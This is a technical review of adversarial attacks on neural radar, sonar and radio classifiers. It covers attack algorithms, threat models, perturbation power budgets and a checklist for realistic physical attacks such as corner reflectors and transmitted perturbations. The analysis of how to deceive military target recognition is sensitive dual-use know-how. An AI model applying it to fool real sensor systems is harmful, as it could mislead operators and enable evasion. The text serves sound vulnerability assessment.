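# Adversarial Examples Against Radar, Sonar and Radio Classifiers

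## How these classifiers work and why small signals can mislead them

Sensor classifiers are programs that identify objects or transmitters from recordings. One identifies the type of vehicle in a radar image, and another identifies the scheme used to encode data from an eighth of a millisecond of radio signal. Armed forces use them for reconnaissance and for electronic warfare, the contest over the use of radio and radar. Civil agencies use similar classifiers to manage radio channels or monitor noise from ships. Over the past decade, much of this work has moved to neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the function labels a collection of examples correctly.

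Even accurate networks trained this way can mislabel an input after tiny, deliberately chosen changes, as Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported for photographs in 2014. Researchers call the altered input an *adversarial example* and the change itself a *perturbation*. Radar, radio and sonar classifiers share this weakness, but the numbers that reach the network come out of a chain of antennas, receivers and signal processing. Anyone with the stored file can edit those numbers directly, which is a *digital attack*. An adversary in the field has to place an object or switch on a transmitter, and its effect must pass through the whole chain. It therefore matters, for any result, whether a real object or transmitter could have produced the change.

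### What reaches the network

*Synthetic aperture radar* (SAR) maps the ground from an aircraft or satellite, through cloud and at night. The radar sends out pulses at successive points along its flight path, and a processor combines the echoes in phase to produce an image as sharp as one from an antenna far longer than the platform could carry. Each pixel records how strongly one patch of ground reflected the pulse back. Metal corners facing the radar appear as bright points and smooth surfaces that deflect the pulse stay dark, so a tank looks like a scatter of dots with a shadow behind it. Software for *automatic target recognition* (ATR) takes a small crop around one object, commonly just the brightness values, and returns a score for each vehicle type in its training data. According to Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) in *SAIPAS*, militaries automate this job because SAR images are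 hard for people to interpret and arrive in large volumes with little time to read them.

Small physical details can change the pattern of dots, even without an adversary. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes a collection that pairs real SAR images with simulated ones. The collection's makers matched the doors, hatches and equipment on their computer models to photographs of the actual vehicles. Features of that size alter the echo at a wavelength of about 3 cm.

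A *high-resolution range profile* (HRRP) keeps only one of the image's two dimensions. It plots echo strength against distance along the radar's line of sight, so the nose, engine intakes and tail of an aircraft appear as separate peaks. Two reflectors give separate peaks if they are at least c/2B apart, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth of the pulse. A bandwidth of 500 MHz separates points 0.3 m apart. A radar can obtain a profile in a fraction of a second, so profiles are useful for aircraft and ships that move too much to be imaged, but the peaks move as the target turns.

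Classifiers can also use motion as an input. An object approaching at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength, and any part that moves separately adds its own shift. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a rotor tip moving at 150 m/s adds a shift of up to 10 kHz, and an arm swinging at 1.5 m/s adds about 100 Hz. The resulting pattern is called the *micro-Doppler signature*. A processor displays it by cutting the echo into short overlapping slices, computing the frequency content of each, and plotting the results as frequency against time. Classifiers use these plots to tell a drone from a bird, or a walking person from a vehicle.

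A communications receiver listens to somebody else's transmission rather than an echo. It stores *IQ samples*, each a pair of numbers (in-phase and quadrature) that records the signal's amplitude and phase at one instant. In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) fed these numbers to a network almost raw, as a 2-by-128 array. The task was *automatic modulation classification* (AMC), recognising how a signal encodes its data without being told. AMC helps eavesdroppers demodulate messages and spectrum managers trace interference. A recogniser must cope with differences between the transmitted and received signals, caused by effects such as fading, timing errors, frequency and phase offsets and noise (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*). An attacker's added signal undergoes the same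 effects on its own path to the receiver.

These classifiers also make mistakes without an attack. Even with a strong signal, O'Shea and colleagues' network sometimes mistook an eight-phase scheme for a four-phase one, because a short recording may happen to contain only phases that both schemes share. A test of an attack has to exclude these errors. The *fooling rate* does this by considering only the inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack and measuring the share it gets wrong under attack.

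Electronic-warfare receivers classify radar signals, much as AMC classifies radio signals. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) explains that electronic support measures sort nearby radars by type, such as surveillance or fire control, while signals intelligence also distinguishes individual radars of the same type. This second task, called *specific emitter identification* (SEI) or RF fingerprinting, relies on small hardware imperfections. Pulses from many radars arrive mixed together, so the software must first sort them into separate trains. It can then summarise each pulse in a short record of measurements or keep the IQ samples within the pulse. Some networks take a time-frequency image of the pulse as input, and one described in the survey takes sequences of carrier frequencies, intervals between pulses, and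 pulse widths. Its developers trained and tested it on 227,843 examples from 67 types of radar.

Light and radio barely travel under water, so the usual sensor is a hydrophone that picks up sound but emits none. Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2026), in *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings*, attribute a ship's sound to its engines, propellers and hull vibration, and note that the mix can reveal the type of ship and even the individual vessel. Navies want that information about vessels they cannot see. Some networks take the sound wave itself as input, while many take a spectrogram, a picture of frequency against time. The spectrogram often uses the Mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does and so gives more room to the low ones.

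Much of the research on attacks uses a few public datasets:

- MSTAR, which a US defence programme collected in the 1990s, holds 14,557 airborne SAR images of ten military vehicle types at a resolution of 0.3 m.
- SAMPLE sets measured MSTAR images beside simulations of the same vehicles under the same radar settings, 2,690 images in all.
- RML2016.10a consists of 220,000 simulated radio signals, each 128 IQ samples long, in 11 modulations and at 20 signal-to-noise ratios from -20 to 18 dB.
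- ShipsEar contains eight hours of recordings of single ships, in five classes, from the Atlantic coast of Spain.
- DeepShip contains more than 45 hours of recordings from waters near Vancouver, in four classes, each made while only one ship was within 2 km of the hydrophone.

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of SAR recognition studies still rely on the MSTAR dataset, although classifiers now score near 99% on it. The paper introduces a dataset of 194,324 images covering 40 vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Methods that did well on older datasets struggled with its changes of angle and setting. Attack studies have been slower to adopt newer datasets, so most of their results concern MSTAR's ten vehicles, parked mostly on the same grass.

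### The formal definition

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, give the standard definition in a form that suits signals. Let x be the input, written as one long list of numbers, and let the classifier compute a score for each class and output the label with the highest score, label(x). The adversarial perturbation r for x is the solution of

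minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x), with x + r a valid input.

The l2 norm, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of r. Radio researchers prefer it because its square is the energy of the perturbation. Researchers who work on photographs more often limit the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label replaces the condition with label(x + r) = target, and usually needs a larger r.

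The last condition in the definition requires only that x + r be an array of the right size with values in the permitted range, so an array can satisfy it even if no radar could have recorded that array. Lemeire and colleagues make the same point about SAR images, where a bound on the norm, or even on visual similarity, does not ensure that the result obeys the physics of image formation.

### Why a directed change beats noise

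A two-class classifier with a straight boundary shows the mechanism. Let its score be s(x) = w·x + b, where a positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The weights w are also the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score changes as each input number changes. Suppose an input scores 2 and the gradient has norm 10.

Adding r changes the score by w·r. For a given size of r, the score falls most, by 10‖r‖, when r points opposite to w. A perturbation of norm 0.2 in that direction therefore brings the score to zero, and a slightly larger one changes the label.

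If the input is a radio signal of 128 IQ samples with an average power of one, its total energy is 128. The perturbation has energy 0.2² = 0.04. The ratio is 0.04/128, about 0.0003 or -35 dB (every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power). Engineers call this ratio the *perturbation-to-signal ratio* (PSR) when they measure both powers at the receiver.

Random noise is far less effective because only the part of it that lies along w affects the score. The 128 samples hold 256 real numbers, so the noise has 256 independent directions, and for noise of norm ρ the part along w is typically ρ/√256, or ρ/16. A typical push of 0.2 therefore takes a norm of 3.2, which is 256 times the energy of a perturbation aligned with w, or 24 dB more. The noise power is then about -11 dB relative to the signal. Even at that power, the noise succeeds only about one time in six, because half of all draws push the score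 the wrong way and most of the rest push it too little.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, make the same argument using the max norm. If each of n inputs changes by ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have average size m, the score moves by εmn. This total grows with n even when ε is fixed, so many negligible changes can add up to a decisive one. In the radio example, where the values are typically about 0.7 and the 256 weights are equal in size, changing each number by 0.0125 is enough to change the decision. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could change by a quarter of the range from black to white.

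They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks, too, behave almost linearly around an input. Taken literally, that claim has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces a network's output along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crosses many separate linear pieces, more than a line in a random direction does.

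The advantage of adversarial perturbations over random noise does not depend on the network being one linear piece, so it holds despite this objection. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary between classes curves only slightly, random noise in d dimensions needs about √d times the norm of the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the classification. Their experiments on image networks agreed closely with the theory. This result is compatible with a network made of many linear pieces, because a surface with many small facets can still be nearly flat overall.

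Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can change the input in only m of the d directions. If those directions are random, the perturbation's norm must be about √(d/m) times as large. An attacker limited to 16 of the 256 directions in the radio example would need roughly four times the norm, or 12 dB more power, and the perturbation would still be far below the noise figure. With 1% of the directions, the factor is ten. This is only a rough guide to the effect of physical constraints, because the changes that a metal plate or a transmitter can make are not a random selection of directions. They may include a very damaging direction or miss all such directions.

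### How researchers compute perturbations

For a real network the gradient is available to anyone who has the model, through the same calculation that trains it. An attack with full knowledge of the model is *white-box*. The usual starting point is the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a network with parameters θ gives a poor score to the true label y. Goodfellow and colleagues' *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes one step uphill:

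r = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and sign replaces each of its entries with +1 or -1, so every input number changes by exactly ε. For radio signals, Sadeghi and Larsson describe a variant, r = α∇ₓL, that keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries and sets α to give the desired power. To target a chosen label, the attacker instead changes the input in the direction that lowers the loss for that label.

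One step is cheap and crude, because the gradient at the clean input is a poor guide further away. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

If a step leaves the allowed set, the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest point in the set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients will seldom do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that rare points with higher loss might exist. FGSM alone is therefore an easy test of a classifier's robustness.

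The allowed set can also encode physical constraints. Π clips each number under a max-norm limit and scales the whole perturbation down under a power limit. If the perturbation has to come from a reflector on the ground, the allowed set shrinks to the patterns that a reflector of some size and position would add to the image. Attackers then usually search over the reflector's size and position, which determine how the pixels change.

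Both methods need the input in advance, and a transmitter that wants to disturb a live signal seldom has it. A *universal perturbation* avoids the problem, since one fixed change works on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked for a v that satisfies two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and label(x + v) ≠ label(x) for at least a share 1 - δ of inputs.

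Their algorithm builds v from a sample of inputs:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next input xᵢ and check whether xᵢ + v already gets a new label. If it does, go on to the next input.
3. If it does not, find the smallest extra change that carries xᵢ + v across the boundary, and add it to v.
4. If v now exceeds the limit ξ, project it back.
5. Keep passing through the sample until v changes the labels of the required share.

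When each pixel could change by at most 10 on a scale of about 250, a single v changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on which of six networks it was made for. These percentages include images that the network had already mislabeled. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed v from 10,000 images, but 500 were enough to produce one that changed the labels of more than 30% of new images.

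An attacker may not know the network either. In such a *black-box* setting the usual resource is *transfer*, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to mislead another. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measure it by computing a perturbation δₓ for each input x on model f and counting how often it changes the output of a different model f′:

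Ω(f, f′) = number of inputs x in the test set for which f′(x + δₓ) ≠ f′(x)

The attacker first trains a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the target, on the same task. The attacker then computes perturbations on the surrogate by any of the methods above and applies them to the unknown target. Papernot and colleagues obtained training labels for their surrogate by sending 800 queries to commercial classifiers at Amazon and Google, which then misclassified 96% and 89% of the altered inputs. Military sensors rarely allow this, because a surveillance receiver does not send its classifications to the transmitter it monitors. The attacker would more likely train the surrogate on similar data and hope that the perturbations also fool the target.

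How often adversarial examples made on one model also fool another varies widely. At least 49% of Papernot and colleagues' examples transferred between deep networks trained on separate parts of one set of handwritten digits. When they made the examples on other kinds of model, such as decision trees, between 1% and 38% fooled the deep network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts the general range at a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data, and recommends designing the perturbation on several surrogate models at once. Universal perturbations on photographs transferred between different networks at rates of 39% to 74%. None of these figures carries over to radar or sonar, where the attacker's recordings may also come from a different sensor, place or angle.

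### How these sensors differ from cameras

A change to a photograph counts as small if a person looking at the picture would not notice it. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known examples changes each pixel by no more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image. But few people look at IQ samples or a range profile, and O'Shea and colleagues found that even an expert cannot readily tell all the modulations apart by eye. Lemeire and colleagues argue that because SAR images are so hard to read, their users depend on algorithms, and an attacker has less need to be subtle. Sonar is a partial exception because trained operators still listen to the signals.

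Other limits replace the requirement that a perturbation be invisible. For a transmitter, the obvious limit is power. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation imperceptible if it is no stronger than the receiver's own noise. Physics also limits what an object can add to an echo and from which angles. Finally, the altered system must still do its job, a requirement that pixel-based studies tend to leave out. A radio that disguises its modulation must still get its message to the intended receiver, and a ship that alters its sound must still be able to sail.

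Because of these limits, a perturbation with a large norm can be easier to produce than one with a small norm. A *corner reflector*, three metal plates at right angles that return a strong echo over a wide range of angles, adds a bright blob to a SAR image. The blob is a large perturbation by any pixel norm, but someone can produce it by building a reflector and placing it beside a truck. A faint pattern over every pixel may have a thousandth of the power, but there may be no arrangement of real objects that would produce it.

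## Stating the threat: what the attacker can change, know and afford

Two tests of the same classifier can reach opposite conclusions if one lets the attacker change pixels in the stored image and the other only lets them place a corner reflector beside a truck. An assessment therefore starts with a description of the attacker that is precise enough for another tester to repeat the attack under the same limits.

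### Where a change can enter

| Entry point | Example | Can an opponent in the field reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Reflectors or absorbing panels on a vehicle, a different engine speed on a ship, a modified waveform from a radio | Yes, if the opponent controls the object |
| The surrounding scene | Reflectors on the ground near a vehicle | Yes, with access to the site before the radar passes |
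| The propagation path | A cloud of metal strips (chaff) between radar and target | Sometimes, and usually only for a short time |
| A separate transmission | A second radio, or an underwater loudspeaker | Yes, within range and at the right frequency |
| The stored data | Edited pixels, IQ samples or sound files | Only by breaking into the system or with an insider's help |

Researchers can test the last entry point most easily, but it is the hardest for an opponent to reach. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, call it *direct access* and point out that it assumes a compromised signal-processing chain. An intruder with that access could often overwrite the label. Direct access is still worth testing because it shows how the classifier behaves when no noise or distortion interferes with the attack.

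### Hiding a signal and disturbing someone else's

An attacker may want to hide its own vehicle or transmission, or to cause someone else's to be misclassified. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first case in a military setting. An eavesdropper uses automatic modulation classification (AMC) to identify the modulation of opposing units' radio messages and intercept them. The units add a small perturbation to their own signal to make the classifier fail. They know every sample before transmitting it, so they can align the perturbation exactly with the signal, and both travel the same path. However, their own receivers must still be able to decode the messages.

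Flowers and colleagues call this arrangement *self-protect*, and the "adversary" in their paper is the sender. They note that an experiment on it can be a vulnerability test for the eavesdropper or a feasibility study for a sender who wants privacy.

Someone who disturbs another party's classification usually needs a universal perturbation, because the perturbation reaches the receiver with its own timing and phase. In shared radio bands, for example, a device that passes for the licensed user can make others leave the channel. In radar, an attacker could leave reflectors near a stranger's truck so that the software reports a tank.

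A separate transmitter can also hide friendly radios. Flowers and colleagues call this *cover* and leave it to future work. One well-powered unit could protect several small radios that have no power to spare, but it would face the same timing problem as a disturber and would also have to keep the friendly link intact.

### Goals and knowledge

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. Its latest final edition, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is open for comment until 18 December 2026. It keeps those headings, but NIST (2026) describes it as focused on agentic systems, meaning programs that act on their own. The 2025 edition is therefore the better fit for a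 sensor classifier.

NIST distinguishes three attacker goals: to deny users a working system (availability), to make the system give wrong outputs (integrity), and to extract private information from it (privacy). An adversarial example is an *evasion attack*, which violates integrity after training. Noise jamming is closer to an attack on availability, since it leaves the operator with no usable answer.

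An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack requires a particular one. Untargeted success can have little practical effect. If a radar classifier labels a T-72 as a T-62, for example, it still reports a tank. Flowers and colleagues saw something similar with a two-phase radio signal, where the attacked network chose the wrong modulation but stayed within the same family. A threat statement should therefore list the errors that would change a decision.

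In NIST's taxonomy, an evasion attack requires control of the test data. The taxonomy has a heading for physically realizable attacks, but all its examples, such as printed spectacle frames and stickers on road signs, involve cameras. It counts SAR as a kind of image but doesn't discuss how an attacker would get a change into one, so a sensor assessment has to add where the change enters.

NIST's scale of attacker knowledge has a gray-box level between white-box and black-box, for attackers who know, for example, the model's architecture but not its parameters. A white-box attacker knows both, as well as the training data and any defences, so this level includes adaptive attacks. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary users, but surveillance receivers have no such interfaces.

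Radio papers sometimes use "black-box" more loosely than NIST does. Sadeghi and Larsson use it for an attack designed on a surrogate model, but Flowers and colleagues point out that this attacker has the target's entire training set. NIST would call that gray-box. This matters because a foreign navy's recordings are much harder to obtain than a public dataset.

### Three ways to state the power

Besides the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), Sadeghi and Larsson introduced the *perturbation-to-noise ratio* (PNR), which divides the perturbation's power by the noise power. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) connects the two:

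PNR [dB] = PSR [dB] + SNR [dB]

At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation with a PSR of -10 dB is as strong as the noise. At an SNR of 18 dB, a perturbation with the same PSR is 8 dB stronger than the noise, and a receiver could more easily notice it.

Flowers and colleagues instead use the *signal-to-jamming energy ratio*, Eₛ/Eⱼ, where Eₛ is the signal's energy per symbol (one step of the modulation) and Eⱼ is the perturbation's. The symbols last equally long for both, so this is PSR turned upside down:

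PSR [dB] = -(Eₛ/Eⱼ) [dB]

A higher Eₛ/Eⱼ therefore means a weaker attack. The attack's ratio to noise is Eⱼ/N₀ [dB] = Eₛ/N₀ [dB] - Eₛ/Eⱼ [dB], where N₀ is the noise power per hertz. Flowers and colleagues treat Eₛ/N₀ as the SNR. But if a receiver takes eight samples per symbol and measures noise over its whole sampled band, its SNR is 9 dB lower than Eₛ/N₀, so two tests reported as 10 dB SNR may involve quite different amounts of noise.

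The symbol ε causes similar confusion. In Flowers and colleagues' FGSM attack it is the change to each I or Q number. For a signal with unit energy per symbol and s samples per symbol,

ε = √(10^(-(Eₛ/Eⱼ)/10) / 2s)

where Eₛ/Eⱼ is in decibels. With s = 8 and Eₛ/Eⱼ = 10 dB, ε is 0.079. Zhang and colleagues use ε for the l2 norm of the whole perturbation:

ε = √(PNR · ‖x‖² / (SNR + 1))

Here PNR and SNR are plain ratios. The recorded input x already contains noise, so dividing its energy by SNR + 1 gives the noise energy. For 128 samples of average power one, an SNR of 10 and a PNR of 1 give ε = √(128/11), or 3.4. The two values of ε differ by a factor of more than 40, yet both correspond to a PSR of -10 dB.

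### What a given PSR costs

PSR describes conditions at the receiver, and distance determines what the attacker must transmit to achieve it. In free space, a transmitter with power Pₜ and antenna gain Gₜ delivers this power to a receiver with gain Gᵣ at distance dₜ:

P = Pₜ Gₜ Gᵣ (λ / 4πdₜ)²

Dividing the attacker's received power by the transmitter's removes the wavelength. The receiver's gain also cancels if it is the same in both directions:

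PSR = (Pₐ Gₐ / Pₜ Gₜ) · (dₜ / dₐ)²

The subscript a marks the attacker's values. Suppose the antennas are equal and the attacker is ten times farther away. The distance term is then 1/100, so a PSR of 1/10, or -10 dB, requires ten times the transmitter's power. Other cases follow from the same formula:

| Attacker's distance ÷ transmitter's distance | Power ratio for PSR -20 dB | Power ratio for PSR -10 dB | Power ratio for PSR 0 dB |
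|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A 1 W signal sent from 1 km away at 2.4 GHz, with unit-gain antennas, loses 100 dB on the way and arrives at -70 dBm (decibels relative to a milliwatt). An attacker's 10 W perturbation sent from 10 km away loses 120 dB and arrives at -80 dBm, so the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is -10 dB. A typical receiver with a bandwidth of 1 MHz has noise near -108 dBm, so the perturbation is about 600 times stronger than the noise and fails Sadeghi and Larsson's test for being imperceptible. To pass the test, the attacker would have to cut the power to about 16 mW, for a PSR of -38 dB.

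Real links can require more power from the attacker. A receiving antenna that points at the transmitter may be 20 dB less sensitive in the attacker's direction, which multiplies the required power by another hundred. The attacker can make up some of this loss with a directional antenna.

In radar, the signal is an echo, so its power falls with the fourth power of distance, while the power of a direct transmission from the target falls only with the square. A small transmitter on the target therefore grows stronger relative to the echo as the radar moves away. The relative strength of a passive reflector beside the target stays about the same, because both echoes travel almost the same distance. Its PSR is roughly its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects, divided by the target's.

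### A checklist for physical realizability

The items below apply to any sensor. A test that leaves one out has in effect given the attacker that advantage for free.

1. Entry point. The stated opponent must be able to reach the place where the change occurs. Lemeire and colleagues criticise an earlier SAR attack for putting scatterers in the target's radar shadow, where there is no pulse for them to reflect.

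2. Timing. The attacker rarely knows where the classifier's recording window starts. Flowers and colleagues moved the window by four samples under an attack with a PSR of -12 dB, and the network's accuracy rose by 20%. At a million samples per second that shift lasts 4 microseconds, in which a radio wave covers 1.2 km.

3. Phase and channel. If the perturbation arrives with a phase error φ, its effect on a linear score shrinks by a factor of cos φ. An error of 60° halves the effect, and restoring it takes four times the power. Beyond 90° the perturbation strengthens the correct label. At 2.4 GHz, a change of 6 cm in the path length turns the phase by about 180°. A sender who perturbs its own signal avoids this problem, because the channel turns both together. It still faces frequency errors in the eavesdropper's receiver, and in Flowers and colleagues' test an error of just 0.1% of the sample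 rate raised accuracy under attack by about 10%. Filters may also remove high frequencies from a perturbation, and power amplifiers can distort it.

4. Viewing angle. According to Lemeire and colleagues, previous simulated attacks with reflectors assumed that the attacker knew the radar's direction and could orient the reflectors perfectly. A fair test fixes the reflectors and then varies the angle. The equivalent for a ship is its heading relative to the hydrophone.

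5. Power or size. A report should give the transmitter's power, the reflector's dimensions or the loudspeaker's output, along with the distance. A stronger transmission is also easier to find. Zhang and colleagues make this part of their defence, which aims to force the sender to use more power and so lose its stealth.

6. Knowledge of the model. The report should list what the attacker had, including the training data, the preprocessing and any defence.

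7. Function. The altered radio or vehicle must still do its job. Reflectors on the ground stay behind when a truck drives off. For a radio, Flowers and colleagues measure the *bit error rate*, the share of bits that the intended receiver gets wrong. To keep this rate unchanged, a two-phase signal with a perturbation at -8 dB needed about 2 dB more transmit power. A 16-point scheme that varies both amplitude and phase coped much worse. With the perturbation at -4 dB, its intended receiver got about 16% of bits wrong even without noise.

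### Grades of evidence

A digital attack shows that some stored input fools the classifier. A simulated physical attack also models the object or transmitter and limits the attacker to what that model can produce. A measured attack uses real hardware and a recording from a real sensor.

Papers do not always label their tests this way. Sadeghi and Larsson describe an attacker who transmits a signal, but their test is digital because, as Flowers and colleagues point out, the perturbation passes through no simulated channel. Flowers and colleagues call their own self-protect attacks "over the air", but they generated the signals, noise and frequency errors in software, which makes the attacks simulated physical ones.

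The same problem affects SAR. Lemeire and colleagues found no validated flight test in the literature, and they observe that researchers commonly write of "physical adversarial attacks" that were evaluated only in simulation. A test that combines real and simulated data is still a simulation. For example, when a computed reflector echo is added to a measured MSTAR image, no radar has recorded the two together.

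Measured tests also vary in how closely they match field conditions. A test over a cable between transmitter and receiver includes real amplifiers and converters but leaves out reflections, movement and most interference. A test over an indoor radio link of a few metres adds some of these. Either test shows that the attack is possible under the conditions tried, and the checklist shows how much those conditions differ from the field.

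A digital test can also make a classifier look safer than it is. A network that withstands every perturbation below some small norm may still be fooled by a corner reflector, which changes the input much more. The test covers a physical attack only if its limits include the change that attack makes.

### Comparison with jamming, decoys and absorbers

Armed forces already have ways to defeat recognition without knowing which classifier they face. They can transmit noise, which raises the background until any recogniser performs poorly, or use decoys that imitate the echo or sound of a real target. Absorbing materials weaken the echo. Because echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, a 10 dB reduction cuts the detection range to 56% of its original value. Lemeire and colleagues place reflector attacks in the same tradition, as a form of *passive jamming*, which degrades a radar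 by reflecting or absorbing its waves. Retraining the network can make an adversarial perturbation useless, but noise, decoys and absorbers keep working.

An adversarial signal requires extra knowledge, which is justified only if the signal achieves something that the same power or the same amount of metal would not. For a transmitter, the obvious control is noise with equal received power and bandwidth, sent through the same channel. In Flowers and colleagues' digital test, FGSM pushed the classifier below random guessing with 8 dB less power than Gaussian noise needed. In free space, that lets an attacker with the same transmitter stand 2.5 times farther away. But in the linear case, a phase error of 60° would remove 6 dB of this 8 dB advantage.

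A sender who wants to hide also has simpler options. Flowers and colleagues suggest that if the eavesdropper already receives a weak signal, lowering the power or aiming the beam away from the eavesdropper may work better than a perturbation. Their results for the 16-point scheme support this. At equal bit error rates, the classifier was less accurate on the plain noisy signal than on signals altered by the two strongest attacks, because the perturbation had harmed the sender's link more than it harmed the eavesdropper.

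An adversarial signal that needs at least as much power as noise may still be worth using if it produces a specific false label or goes unnoticed. An operator who sees a screen full of noise knows something is wrong and can switch to another sensor, but may not question a confident label of "civilian truck". A test of this benefit has to measure how often the classifier gives the intended false label and whether operators or detection software notice the attack.

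A suitable control for reflectors is to place the same number, of the same size, at random positions around the target. If the random layout fools the classifier nearly as often as the optimised one, the attacker did not need the optimisation, and ordinary bright clutter can also confuse the classifier.

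## Testing SAR target recognition by editing the image

Researchers first attacked SAR target recognition by editing stored images, and much of the research still uses this method. The tester takes an image of one vehicle, scales its pixel values to between 0 and 1, computes a perturbation and adds it just before the image enters the classifier. A common limit on the perturbation is a max norm of 16/255, which means that no pixel changes by more than about 6% of the brightness range.

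This kind of test shows how close the classifier's decision boundary lies to real images. It does not model the radar, so the limit on pixel changes does not reflect what each change would require on the ground. If pixel values are proportional to echo amplitude, brightening a patch of grass from 0.10 to 0.163 requires 2.6 times as much returned power, and darkening it to 0.037 requires removing 86% of the power. The same increase on a bright vehicle pixel at 0.90 requires only 14% more power. A perturbation of an 88 by 88 pixel image can change all 7,744 pixels independently, whereas a real reflector always spreads over several adjacent pixels.

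Some digital attacks use a model of radar scattering to choose which pixels to edit. Lemeire and colleagues see this as preparation for a physical attack, but point out that the edited image still does not specify anything someone could deploy.

### Gradient attacks and their adaptation to SAR

The first studies, from about 2020, applied gradient attacks designed for photographs to SAR networks. They found that adversarial examples transferred well between SAR models and that more complex models were more vulnerable, according to *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022).

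Those attacks are still the usual baseline, but their reported strength varies. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, ran a ten-step PGD attack with full knowledge of a ResNet-18 network and fooled it on 99.6% of SAMPLE images, with pixel changes limited to 16/255. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, attacked eight networks trained on MSTAR and report white-box averages of 69.8% for FGSM and 73.0% for PGD. Their image-quality figures suggest that FGSM typically changed each pixel by about 7/255, less than half the SAMPLE limit, which may explain part of the difference. But an iterative attack with full access to the model should beat a single-step attack by more than three points, so the baseline may be weaker than it could be.

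Speckle makes SAR harder to attack for someone who lacks access to the target model. Each pixel sums echoes from many small reflectors, such as blades of grass. These echoes reinforce or cancel one another, so uniform ground looks grainy. A perturbation can overfit to the grain of one image and to the surrogate model's response to it. The *speckle-variant attack*, from 2022, changes the speckle pattern while computing the perturbation to improve transfer. Lemeire and colleagues describe related methods that suppress speckle with random masks, favour low frequencies, or disturb the network's intermediate features instead of only its final scores.

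*TAN* (2023) presents a method for learning perturbations that transfer to other networks. A generator network alters the image in one pass, and an attenuator network is trained to remove the perturbation's effect while preserving the image, so the generator has to learn perturbations that survive this. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, none of the other five networks recognised more than 11.0% of the altered MSTAR images, compared with up to 33.8% under six gradient attacks. Altering each image took about 2 ms. However, the surrogate and the other five networks had all learned from the same MSTAR training set.

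### One perturbation for many images

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack*, tested an attacker without access to that training set. They trained surrogates on SARSIM, a public collection of images simulated from computer models of vehicles and published details of the MSTAR radar. They computed universal perturbations and added them to 1,000 measured MSTAR images that all eight victim networks classified correctly. Their best combination of surrogate and method fooled these networks on an average of 64.6% of the images at 16/255.

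They also tested random noise within the same limit, and some networks failed on that alone. The table gives fooling rates, averaging 62.4%, for another of their universal perturbations. For the last column, they added multiplicative noise, a stand-in for speckle, to the perturbed image.

| Victim network | Uniform random noise | Universal perturbation | Universal perturbation plus speckle-like noise |
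|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 24.5% | 68.2% | 56.8% |
| VGG11 | 6.4% | 51.2% | 38.7% |
| ResNet50 | 2.6% | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 62.9% | 79.6% | 70.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 44.4% | 75.0% | 63.1% |
| AConvNet | 0% | 38.3% | 15.2% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 72.9% | 76.6% | 73.2% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.2% | 43.0% | 19.7% |

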